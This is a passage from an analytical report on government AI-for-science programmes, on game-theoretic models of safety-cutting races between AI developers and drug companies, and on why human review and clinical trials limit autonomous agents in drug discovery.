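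Many of the 19 projects would also limit their agents to work on a computer. In the biology and environment programme, four of the five work on models of clouds, water or the ground. Judging by their titles, six to eight of the 19 would control equipment or take part in physical experiments, at most 7 per cent of all the projects. One of these, on catalysts, aims for "closed-loop autonomous discovery". Another would use agents to design fusion experiments and act as a "co-pilot" while they run, which sounds more like an assistant.

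Titles are weak evidence. A team may use an agent without saying so in the title, or call a program "agentic" because the word helps to win grants. The lists contain about 40 per cent of the mission's projects, and half of those come from a programme that does a lot of environmental modelling. Some projects at other laboratories lean further towards autonomy. Los Alamos National Laboratory leads one called "An Autonomous AI Framework for Closed-Loop Nuclear Fuel Qualification". Qualification means showing that a fuel will behave safely in a reactor, so a closed loop would help to produce the safety evidence. It is unclear from the title whether a person approves that evidence at the end.

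The largest grant in the July round, by contrast, went to a project that keeps people in the research process. Prometheus, a $60 million project led by Idaho National Laboratory, aims to halve the time needed to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* describes its method as "human-in-the-loop workflows". If the team meets its target, it will achieve the doubling of speed that the mission promises with people still involved.

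However, all awardees get access to the mission's agent frameworks, so a team that won its grant with a predictive model could add an agent later.

### Who pays for the mission

The argument over funding shows what the government will give up to move faster. Most of the money for Genesis comes out of the department's regular annual budget, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* by IFP, a Washington think tank. Some of the first $320 million in awards went to programmes that had opened in 2024, before the mission existed.

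The DOE Office of Science requested $7.1 billion for 2027, a cut of $1.1 billion or 13 per cent, while making AI and Genesis a primary focus. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the administration also asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research in most fields, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that the grants for Genesis were a good idea but could not replace the foundation's work.

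Scientists had worried about this from the start. When the department set up new offices for AI and fusion, the journalist Adrian Cho quoted an observer who warned that "we can't abandon the rest of science". A year later, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Gil and the critics may be arguing about different things, because if the total shrinks and Genesis is protected, other research loses money even if nobody diverts funds.

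Some of the cuts would hurt the mission itself by leaving it with less data to analyse. Gil told Congress that data were "the heart of the equation". AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reports that the request would cut environmental modelling by 76 per cent, direct what remained towards AI and Genesis, and close the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement (ARM) facility, which collects data on clouds and weather. One of the Genesis projects in the biology and environment programme is called "ARM-Driven Simulation for Physical Insight Research Engine".

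### China, Britain and the European Union

China's cabinet, the State Council, put science first among the uses of AI in the "AI Plus" plan it published in August 2025. The plan calls for large scientific models, shared datasets, and smarter research platforms and facilities to support a new, AI-driven way of doing research. A laboratory could meet these goals with predictors and assistants, without autonomous agents. The plan also sets an economy-wide target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices, which should reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027.

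Britain has asked for autonomy much more directly. In 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government created to fund high-risk projects, invited proposals for "AI scientists", meaning systems that come up with hypotheses, design and run the experiments, and analyse the results. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2026 that ARIA had chosen 12 of 245 proposals and was giving each about £500,000 for nine months. People would supply the initial research question and oversee the work. By the definitions used here, ARIA was paying for agents, but its total funding of about £6 million was tiny compared with the American programme's.

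The European Commission published a strategy for AI in science in October 2025. Its main initiative, RAISE, is meant to pool computing power, data, researchers and money from across Europe. The largest single measure was €600 million for access to computing. Scientists could use that computing for agents as easily as for simulations, but the main measures do not depend on AI systems that choose their own experiments.

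Of the four programmes, only the American and British ones clearly include AI that directs experiments among their goals. Most of the American funding goes to other things, so the size of a programme's budget is a poor indicator of how much autonomy it is meant to produce.

China has also begun trying to keep AI agents from rivals. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers installing a restricted model abroad, but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies must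 register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

This is good evidence that Beijing considers agents strategically valuable, but weaker evidence about research systems in particular. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Under the exemptions, a foreign laboratory could still use a Chinese model over the internet and, if the provider allowed it, let the model direct its robots. The restrictions would most affect laboratories that want to keep their data on their own computers, as drug companies often do.

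### How much the race explains

If competition between countries is pushing governments towards autonomous research agents, we would expect governments to cite what rivals are doing when they make decisions, and those decisions to be hard to explain without that competition. The American decisions fit the first expectation better than the second.

Trump named no rival country in his order, but in April 2026 Gil described China as a pace-setter and asked Congress for more support to stay ahead. He said that time was the one luxury the United States did not have, and pointed in particular to a shortage of government supercomputers for AI. China's progress is plainly part of his case for spending, and the request would be harder to defend without it. But supercomputers serve simulations and confined tools as well as agents, and Gil warned of "strategic surprise" without giving an example of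 a Chinese robotic laboratory that had beaten an American one.

Domestic needs mostly explain the choice of projects. The United States would want cheaper nuclear power and a more reliable electricity grid even if no other country used AI. Critical minerals are a mixed case, because officials worry about depending on foreign suppliers, but a supplier can cut off exports without having any AI. The programmes that opened in 2024 cannot have resulted from an order that came a year later.

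The proposed cuts fit the race explanation worst. A government that feared losing its scientific lead would not normally try to halve the budget of its main funder of basic research. An official might reply that AI now matters more than everything else combined, so research would still move faster on a smaller budget with more AI in it. That position is coherent, but it assumes that the 1,000-fold speedups in calculations would carry over to whole research programmes.

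The Manhattan Project is a more awkward precedent than the order suggests. Its scientists began work fearing a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued. Fear of a rival can start a programme that then continues for other reasons. Similarly, a laboratory that removed its review steps to keep up with China would not automatically restore them if it learned that Chinese laboratories had kept theirs.

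Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that countries are racing toward a single breakthrough. He argues that the advantage will go to whichever country spreads AI most effectively through its research and industry, which takes skills, infrastructure and close ties between universities and companies. China's 70 per cent target fits this view. If Ding is right, a country loses less through confinement than Gil's testimony implies, because ten thousand chemists with a good AI assistant could matter more than a few laboratories that run all night without a chemist.

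## When a competitor can afford to hold back

Ding's argument is about how much a country loses by holding back. That loss also depends on what its rivals do, and they too must consider what everyone else will do. Economists and AI researchers model such situations as races in which every competitor can go faster by taking less care.

### A race between careful and careless teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

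A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival builds an AI that works, the team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is what Armstrong and colleagues call the *enmity* between teams. If $e$ is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity would mostly reflect the money they lose by coming second.

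Each of the $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$. A weaker team can often win by taking more risks if $\mu$ is small, but rarely if $\mu$ is large, because skill then usually decides the race.

The researchers looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses $s=\mu/(en)$, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions. If everyone knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins and chooses $s=\Delta/e$, again up to a maximum of 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team.

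The table applies their formulas to races with $\mu=2$ and shows the chance of a disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, $e=1$ | 5 teams, $e=1$ | 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | 5 teams, $e=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is more likely when there are more rivals and greater enmity between them. The researchers were surprised to find that it is also more likely when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team an added reason to cut precautions.

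Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, with $\mu=4$ and $e=0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Only weak teams cut precautions in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

The race also hurts the competitors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with a formula for each firm's expected payoff. For two firms with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capabilities, that payoff is 0.29, compared with 0.50 if both took every precaution.

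### Two drug companies and their reviews

The same model can describe confinement if $s$ is the share of review steps a company keeps. Suppose two companies are looking for a drug against the same protein. As in the earlier example, each needs 15 cycles and spends half a day reviewing each batch, so dropping every review would save 7.5 days, which is one unit on the model's scale. Company A is three days ahead of company B, a lead of 0.4 units.

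In the original model, a company that dropped all its reviews would certainly cause a disaster. If enmity is 0.2, both companies keep all their reviews. B could overtake A by dropping slightly more than six, but that would create a 40 per cent chance of disaster, so B could expect only 0.6 from winning, compared with 0.8 from losing. If enmity is 0.8, A has to drop half its reviews to make overtaking unattractive to B.

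Hardly anyone believes that skipping all 15 molecule reviews makes a disaster certain, so suppose the chance is 10 per cent, each skipped review adds equally to it, and enmity is 0.2. B can now overtake a fully confined A with only a 4 per cent risk of disaster, so it expects 0.96 from winning, compared with 0.8 from losing. To protect its lead, A keeps only six reviews, the most it can keep without letting B get ahead by skipping all 15. A's nine skipped reviews create a 6 per cent chance of disaster, whereas the chance was zero when skipping reviews was ten times as dangerous.

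If $d$ is the chance of disaster when a company drops all its reviews, both companies can stay fully confined when

$$\Delta\ge\min\left(1,\frac{e}{d}\right)$$

B keeps its reviews if A's lead is greater than anything B could gain by dropping them, or if the danger is great enough to deter it. With a three-day lead and a 10 per cent danger, B holds back only if it would lose no more than 4 per cent of the prize by coming second. If neither company knows which is ahead, both keep every review only when $\mu\ge 2e/d$, where $\mu$ is the largest possible difference in skill, $e$ is the enmity between them and $d$ is the danger. With an enmity of 0.2, differences in skill would have to be worth up to 30 days for this to happen.

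These conditions are hard to meet, and they suggest that competitors are most likely to abandon confinement where it seems least necessary. A manager who thinks an unsupervised loop will at worst waste some chemicals has little reason to let a competitor get ahead for the sake of caution.

### Seeing what a rival does

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. When it is high, the only equilibrium is *pacing*, in which the firms slow down to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk,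 either equilibrium is possible, so a firm's choice may depend on what it expects its rival to do.

For two firms that are level with each other and with safety, pacing pays better than racing when

$$\lambda\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the disaster risk from racing, summarised as a constant rate, $g$ is the speed of safety as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and $\alpha-\beta$ is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race. If racing makes profits grow by 10 per cent a year and safety moves at half the top speed, pacing is better for both firms when the disaster risk from racing exceeds about 5 per cent a year. Reviewing batches of molecules seems unlikely to prevent a danger of that size to the whole industry, though an agent working with dangerous viruses might create one.

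In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that competing AI laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma only when the risk is low. Each firm then does better by racing, whatever the others do. When the risk is high enough, a firm prefers to stop if its rival also stops, and the difficulty is coordination. Gilson (2026) quotes Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calling the competition "a classic prisoner's dilemma", which would give an executive no selfish reason to stop even if every competitor did. Fudenberg and Koh note, however, that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too.

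The two groups of researchers seem to disagree about information because they mean different kinds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team learns how strong its rivals are and then chooses its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm sees its rival stop and can respond, which makes it safer to stop first. A drug company might therefore ease the pressure on its rivals by letting them verify its review rules, but increase it by revealing how close it is to a drug.

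Even this kind of openness does not always help. If firms have little trust in each other's rationality, they race until a disaster happens. With moderate trust, faster news of a rival's decision can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop.

### How drug research differs from a single race

Drug companies compete for many prizes. The first drug in a class doesn't always earn the most, so a company that comes second can often still earn a substantial amount. Patents make the competition somewhat more winner-takes-all, since only one company can own a given molecule, but a rival can often patent a different molecule that acts on the same protein. In some models of patent races, a company that falls far behind may give up, and the leader can then keep its reviews without risking its lead.

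*To regulate or not* (2019) models something closer to an industry that sells products year after year. In each round, firms share a market in proportion to their speed. A firm that skips precautions goes faster, but others may find out, and then nobody uses its products that round.

Suppose two firms split a market equally, and one could work $s$ times as fast by dropping its reviews. Its share would rise from a half to $s/(1+s)$, but the firm would lose by dropping them if the chance of discovery were greater than $(s-1)/(2s)$. For the slow laboratory in the earlier examples, where dropping the review cuts the cycle from 7 days to 6.5, a 4 per cent chance is enough to deter it. For the fast laboratory, where the cycle falls from 1.5 days to one, the chance must be 17 per cent. Real market shares depend on much more than research speed, so the temptation is probably smaller in both cases.

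Drug companies also deal with the same rivals for decades. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to hold back now, but that this works less well the longer a firm can hide its progress. It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a chemist or a program approved a batch of molecules. A competitor may not learn that a company has dropped its human reviews until that company's drugs start arriving sooner.

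A large prize can make great risks worthwhile even for a firm that would bear all the losses itself. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game, designed by Domingos and Han, in which two companies move forward 1 step per round if they play safe and 1.5 if they take risks. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The leader gets a prize, but a company that took risks may lose all its earnings, including the prize.

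*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a race in which each company must choose one policy for the whole race. Two safe companies then have a reason to stay safe only if constant risk-taking carries at least a 51.5 per cent chance of ruin. When people played the race as a game, those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. A losing company is therefore the most likely to drop its reviews, and it may tempt others to do the same.

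A laboratory accident may also injure outsiders, such as patients or neighbours, and the company may pay for only part of the damage. If company B expected to bear half the loss from a disaster, it would hold back only when coming second meant losing at most 2 per cent of the prize, instead of 4 per cent.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies three sources of pressure to race: how heavily firms discount the future, the harm they cause others, and the contest for the prize. Only the contest requires a rival, so an agreement between competitors would not remove all the pressure. A drug company without competitors, for example, might still drop a review that mainly protects other people.

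### Sytsma's two economies

The race models take the size of the prize as given. Sytsma (2025) estimated how much more a whole economy might produce with AI agents than with AI tools, in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Sytsma simulated 2025 to 2045 in a Tool World, where AI only helps people, and an Agent World, where it can also replace them in research and every other kind of work.

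Economic growth in the model comes partly from new ideas, and the supply of ideas depends on the number of *effective researchers*. If $H$ is the number of human researchers and $N$ the number of AI researchers, the two worlds have

$$R_{\text{tool}}=(1+\psi_{\text{tool}})H,\qquad R_{\text{agent}}=H+\psi_{\text{agent}}N$$

Here $\psi_{\text{tool}}$ is the extra output a tool gives each person, between 0.1 and 0.9. The other factor, $\psi_{\text{agent}}$, is the output of one AI researcher relative to one person's, and is at least 1.

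With 1,000 human researchers and a $\psi_{\text{tool}}$ of 0.5, Tool World has the equivalent of 1,500 researchers. The best possible tools raise that to 1,900, and any further increase requires more people. Agent World can add 10,000 AI researchers, each three times as productive as a person, which would give it the equivalent of 31,000. Even with the best tools, Tool World would need more than 16,000 people to match that. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys and how many agents that hardware can run.

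Many of these quantities are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges. These were the results.

| | No further AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average output in 2045, compared with Tool World | 0.97 | 1.00 | 3.55 |

An economy that grew at 5.8 per cent for 20 years would end up only about 2.1 times as large as one that grew at 2.0 per cent. The average output in the last row is higher than this ratio implies because in a few runs the agents make the economy grow explosively. At the median growth rates, Agent World ends up about 1.7 times as large, which is still an enormous gain.

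Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of the runs, by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs the agents were inefficient and the economy had too little computing hardware to run many of them.

Sytsma also estimated that the safety or other benefits of tools would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for the output lost up to 2045. The lower figure is for a very risk-averse planner, who gives little weight to the runs with explosive growth. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times.

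Agents barely improved growth when they made up less than a quarter of the research workforce. At 90 per cent or more, their advantage by 2045 was at least 15 percentage points a year, and some figures in the report are as high as 30. Sytsma's explanation is that new ideas become harder to find, and only a very large research workforce can overcome this.

The threshold arises partly from measuring agents as a share of all researchers. With 1,000 human researchers, raising the share from 10 to 50 per cent takes 889 more agents, while raising it from 50 to 90 per cent takes 8,000 more. Agents were also cheap and plentiful in the runs with a 90 per cent share, so a laboratory could not expect the same result by dismissing most of its scientists. If the threshold is real, a country loses very little by keeping its own AI confined while its rivals have only partly switched to agents.

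### The ceiling on tools

Sytsma admits that Agent World's win is unsurprising, because the model defines Tool World as limited by the human population. The best tool adds 0.9 of a researcher to each person, while the worst agent counts as a whole researcher and needs no person. Sytsma based the range for tools on estimates that AI had raised productivity by 14 to 60 per cent in various tasks, and allowed some room for improvement.

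Tools have already passed that ceiling in parts of research. Astellas reportedly cut the time needed for one stage of drug discovery by 70 per cent, more than a threefold speed-up, while its researchers still make the decisions. A tool could also have produced the 2.3-fold gain in the TasteVal experiments. These results cover only selected tasks, whereas $\psi_{\text{tool}}$ is meant to describe all research. But if tools could triple every researcher's output, Tool World would grow faster than in any of the simulations.

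The comparison covers agents doing ordinary jobs as well as research, and the report doesn't give a separate figure for research. A country could confine the AI in its laboratories and still let agents process invoices, so confining only scientific AI would reduce growth by less than 3.8 percentage points.

Sytsma assumes that developers can make agents safe and that the economy adjusts without mass unemployment or political resistance. Sytsma defends these assumptions as a way to estimate the largest possible benefit, which policymakers can then weigh against the risks, and adds that the case for tools becomes stronger if nobody can make agents reliably safe. That is a reasonable purpose for a model, but under these assumptions the results can't show that giving up confinement would be worth the danger.

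The model also contains only one economy and no competing firms. Sytsma acknowledges that it cannot be used to predict whether a country that stayed with tools would catch up by importing technology or fall permanently behind. It is even less applicable to a single company. New ideas in the model raise productivity everywhere, so a drug company that used its own AI only as a tool would still benefit from better instruments and methods that agents discovered elsewhere.

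A company's incentive can also be much larger than the gain to the economy. If two companies are about to find nearly the same drug, dropping the reviews might bring it to patients only a week earlier, but the company that finishes first may take most of its rival's sales. The pressure on a company therefore depends mainly on what it can take from competitors or lose to them, which growth figures don't measure.

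### Jones on growth and extinction

In Agent World, AI can replace people in every task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, doubt that the economy will reach that point soon. They treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so the slowest tasks limit total output, much as in Amdahl's law.

Preliminary estimates put US growth at only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if automation continues as it has in the past. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, they show growth exploding, but not until around 2060. These estimates suggest that a country could keep its AI confined for some time without falling nearly as far behind as Agent World implies.

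But the explosion comes only when machines take over the last human tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives deciding "what hypothesis to test" as an example of work that people must still do. Confinement would deliberately keep that decision with people. A competitor would lose little by this while other tasks were also slow, but much more once the decision was one of the few tasks left to people.

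In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones also asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In one model, an AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Under one common assumption, society should use the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent.

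Medical progress raises the acceptable risk. In a second model, society takes on the whole risk at once when it adopts the AI. If the AI only makes people richer, and extra income loses its value at the faster rate, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 per cent. If it also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the figure rises to 29 per cent. Without the longer lives, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7 per cent. Drug research is therefore perhaps the hardest field in which to argue for confinement, because patients may die while they wait for a slower tool.

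However, Jones compares having the AI with not having it, and confined tools could provide some of the same cures. Suppose tools alone halved the death rate but left growth at 2 per cent a year, and switching to agents added only wealth. Jones's equation then gives an acceptable risk of about 4 per cent for the switch. If tools achieved only half of that reduction in deaths, the acceptable risk would be about 18 per cent. The case for agents therefore depends on how many more lives they would save than good tools would. Where experiments and clinical trials take up most of the time, that number may be fairly small.

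Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, or nearly 120 times the average GDP per person. At that rate, tools would be worth Sytsma's estimate of their cost up to 2045 if they lowered everyone's chance of dying in an AI disaster by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points. Many AI researchers consider the total risk larger, though confining scientific AI would remove only part of it.

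A government might make that trade for its whole population, but a drug company that held back would bear the cost alone while everyone shared the safety. Gilson reports that Jones found the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk averaged about 8 per cent of GDP, but was zero in about a third of his simulations, where the risk was negligible or the spending wouldn't work. A company that confines its own AI while its rivals release theirs may likewise fail to reduce the risk of a global disaster. It can still prevent accidents in its own laboratory without its rivals' cooperation.

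## What holds autonomy back in drug research

Competition gives drug companies reasons to drop review steps, but other features of drug research discourage this. Agents make mistakes, patients take months to respond to a treatment, regulators want evidence, and a patent needs a human inventor. Each of these may give companies a lasting reason to prefer confined tools, or it may only delay the switch to agents. To tell which, we can ask whether a company would still keep a person in the loop if its agent made no more mistakes than its chemists.

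### A misplaced label

In September 2026 PharmaVoice and BioPharma Dive published the story of an AI chemistry agent that made a small error and carried on. In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, Mukherjee (2026) used the story to ask what happens when the next decision is based on a wrong answer. The agent had to find out whether a molecule had known side effects on the liver and bile ducts. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) appear to have published the same case in *ChemToolAgent*, with a log of every step. Their agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and could use 29 programs.

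Chemists often write a molecule as a string of letters and symbols in a notation called SMILES. The agent correctly chose a program that predicts side effects, but it put the word "SMILES:" in front of the string, and the program rejected the input as invalid. The agent then tried to repair the string with another program, which returned the same error message. Finally, it asked a general-purpose AI model about "a compound with both isothiazolone and sulfonamide-like structures", without giving it the molecule itself. The model replied that such compounds might harm the liver, so the agent wrongly answered yes.

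The description was wrong too. The string stands for timolol and brinzolamide, which doctors prescribe together as eye drops for glaucoma, and neither contains an isothiazolone. By the last step, the agent was running queries about a substance unrelated to the question. In a drug project, a false warning like this could make a team abandon a good molecule. The team might never discover the mistake, because it would have stopped testing the molecule.

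*ChemOrch* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which an early malformed string ruins all later reasoning, and suggests that software should detect the error and go back. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that an agent retry with a corrected input, switch programs or ask a person. The agent in the log repeated its mistake when it retried, switched to a less reliable source, and never asked anyone.

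A chemist using a confined tool would have seen the first error message and probably fixed the input in seconds. A few lines of code to remove the label would also have solved the problem, so clerical errors like this one are a weak reason to prefer confined tools.

Newer models still make mistakes that are harder to catch. *Crucible* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,078 chemistry tasks and found that at least one answer fell short of full marks on 1,005 of them. When planning how to make a molecule, the agents most often proposed reaction conditions that differed from the reference answer, though different conditions might also work. When identifying a molecule from data, they most often got the right atoms in the wrong arrangement. Both arrangements have the same mass, so measuring the mass would not reveal the error. In a closed loop, the next design would start from the wrong structure.

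### How errors add up over a long run

If each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$, and one failure spoils the result, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

$$R=p^{\,n}$$

An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right will complete 50 steps without an error only about 61 per cent of the time, because $0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$. To be 90 per cent sure of a sound result, a company would have to stop it after about ten steps. If the agent got 99.9 per cent of its steps right, it could run for about 105 steps.

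Checks change this considerably. Suppose somebody checks the work after every $k$ steps and catches a share $d$ of the faulty blocks, and the agent repeats any block that fails. The chance that the final result is sound is then

$$R=\left(\frac{p^{k}}{p^{k}+(1-d)(1-p^{k})}\right)^{n/k}$$

The table shows the results for a 50-step task, assuming that $p$ is 0.99, the checker catches nine faulty blocks in ten, and good blocks always pass.

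| When somebody checks | Average number of checks | Average number of steps, with repeats | Chance of a sound result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 50 | 61% |
| At the end | 1.6 | 78 | 94% |
| Every ten steps | 5.5 | 55 | 95% |
| Every step | 50.5 | 50.5 | 95% |

Checking only once, at the end, makes the result almost as reliable as constant checking, but it wastes a lot of work, which is expensive if the steps are physical experiments. Checking every ten steps avoids most of the waste. By this arithmetic, occasional reviews are enough if the reviewer can judge ten steps together as well as a single step. IPT's *Digital*, an article on AI agents, warns that without human review at each handoff, a workflow will treat an early error as fact.

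The formula applies equally when the checker is a program. Weinberger, co-chief executive of Owkin, which sells AI agents to drug companies, described to BioPharma Dive the idea that people could step out of many steps once AI can review the work better than they can. Errors therefore give companies a lasting reason to check their agents' work, but only a temporary reason to have people do it.

### When the reviewer misses the pattern

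The formula also assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch every error. In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case where this was false. A European drug maker used an AI tool to rate the risk of problems in its factories, and its quality team approved every rating. Months later, a periodic review found that one site had never received a high rating.

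The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a problem's description contained none of the terms the model had learned, such as "sterile", it rated the problem low or medium. Some of these problems should have been rated high, but each rating had looked plausible to the person approving it. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

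This tool was confined and had a human review step, but it still failed. When reviewers cannot see an error in a single case, $d$ is close to zero, and more reviews of the same kind do not help. A company could get more from its chemists by asking them to look for patterns across several batches than by having them approve every molecule.

### The years in the clinic

Even a flawless agent would have to wait for clinical trials. Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, and phase 3 trials try to confirm this in larger groups. The table combines estimates for laboratory work from *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul and colleagues, 2010) with figures from the trade association BIO for trials between 2011 and 2020.

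| Stage | Years | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a first active molecule | 1.0 | 80% |
| Developing it into a promising series | 1.5 | 75% |
| Improving the best molecules | 2.0 | 85% |
| Safety studies before human trials | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 58% |
| Official review | 1.3 | 91% |

That makes 16 years, of which trials and official review take 10.5. The total is only a rough guide because the two sources measured time differently.

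AI has already shortened the laboratory stages. Scientific American reports that Roche said in March 2026 it had developed a cancer drug candidate 25 per cent faster with AI. A 70 per cent saving has been reported at Astellas, where researchers still make the decisions. In the table, a saving of that size would cut the time between a first active molecule and a drug candidate from 3.5 years to about one, and the total to 13.6 years. A closed loop that did that remaining year of work instantly would shorten the 13.6 years by less than 8 per cent.

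Companies can also save time on paperwork. McKinsey's *Agentic AI* describes a system that plans how to extract trial data, analyses them and drafts the report with little human input. It cut the time between the final trial data and the finished report from 12 weeks to six. This system is an agent, but it does not choose anyone's treatment, and people can read its report before sending it to a regulator.

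Waiting for patients' results is much harder to avoid, since a trial that measures their health after a year takes at least a year. The chief executive of Novartis expects AI to cut drug development from 12 years to eight within a decade, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*. By the figures above, laboratory work before the safety studies takes only 4.5 years, so some of that four-year saving would almost certainly have to come from trials.

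Long clinical trials reduce what a company gains from autonomy in the laboratory, but they don't make a tool better than an agent. If trials became much shorter, a week saved in the laboratory would be a larger share of total development time, and companies would be more tempted to drop reviews.

Failure rates in clinical trials strengthen the case for predictive tools more than for autonomous agents. Only about 8 per cent of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market, so a company needs about 13 candidates for each approval. If better predictions raised the phase 2 success rate from 29 to 40 per cent, it would need about nine. A closed-loop system cannot easily learn to make this improvement, because it learns from laboratory measurements, and clinical results arrive years later. It may even get very good at finding molecules that do well in laboratory tests that are poor predictors of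 how a drug works in patients.

Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, told Scientific American that his field fails 90 per cent of the time. He sees two remedies: running far more experiments at the same failure rate, or building more precise models of disease, which his institute chose. Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, likewise said that brute force would produce a slightly better drug but no breakthrough, although his company runs robotic laboratories. Better disease models would help agents too, but a company can get much of the models' value by querying them without an agent.

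### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Singh Deo puts the phase 1 success rate of AI-discovered molecules at 80 to 90 per cent, compared with the usual 52 per cent, but notes that these trials mostly test safety. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted successes in 21 of 24 phase 1 trials and four of ten phase 2 trials. The usual phase 2 rate is 29 per cent, so even if AI made no difference, ten trials would produce at least four successes about a third of the time.

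One of the best-known phase 2 results is for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to block and to design the molecule. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper cited by BioPharm International (2026), the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients, so the result was encouraging but far from conclusive.

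Takeda announced in December 2025 that zasocitinib had met its main goals in two phase 3 trials against psoriasis. Nimbus Therapeutics had found the molecule with software that relied heavily on simulating the physics of binding, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. Other candidates have failed. In 2025 Recursion, whose robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, dropped its lead drug after longer-term data did not confirm early signs of benefit. The drug came from a much earlier version of the company's screening method, so its failure is weak evidence about the current one. In September 2026, Primack and Rychlewski still judged in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that the industry had more rhetoric than results.

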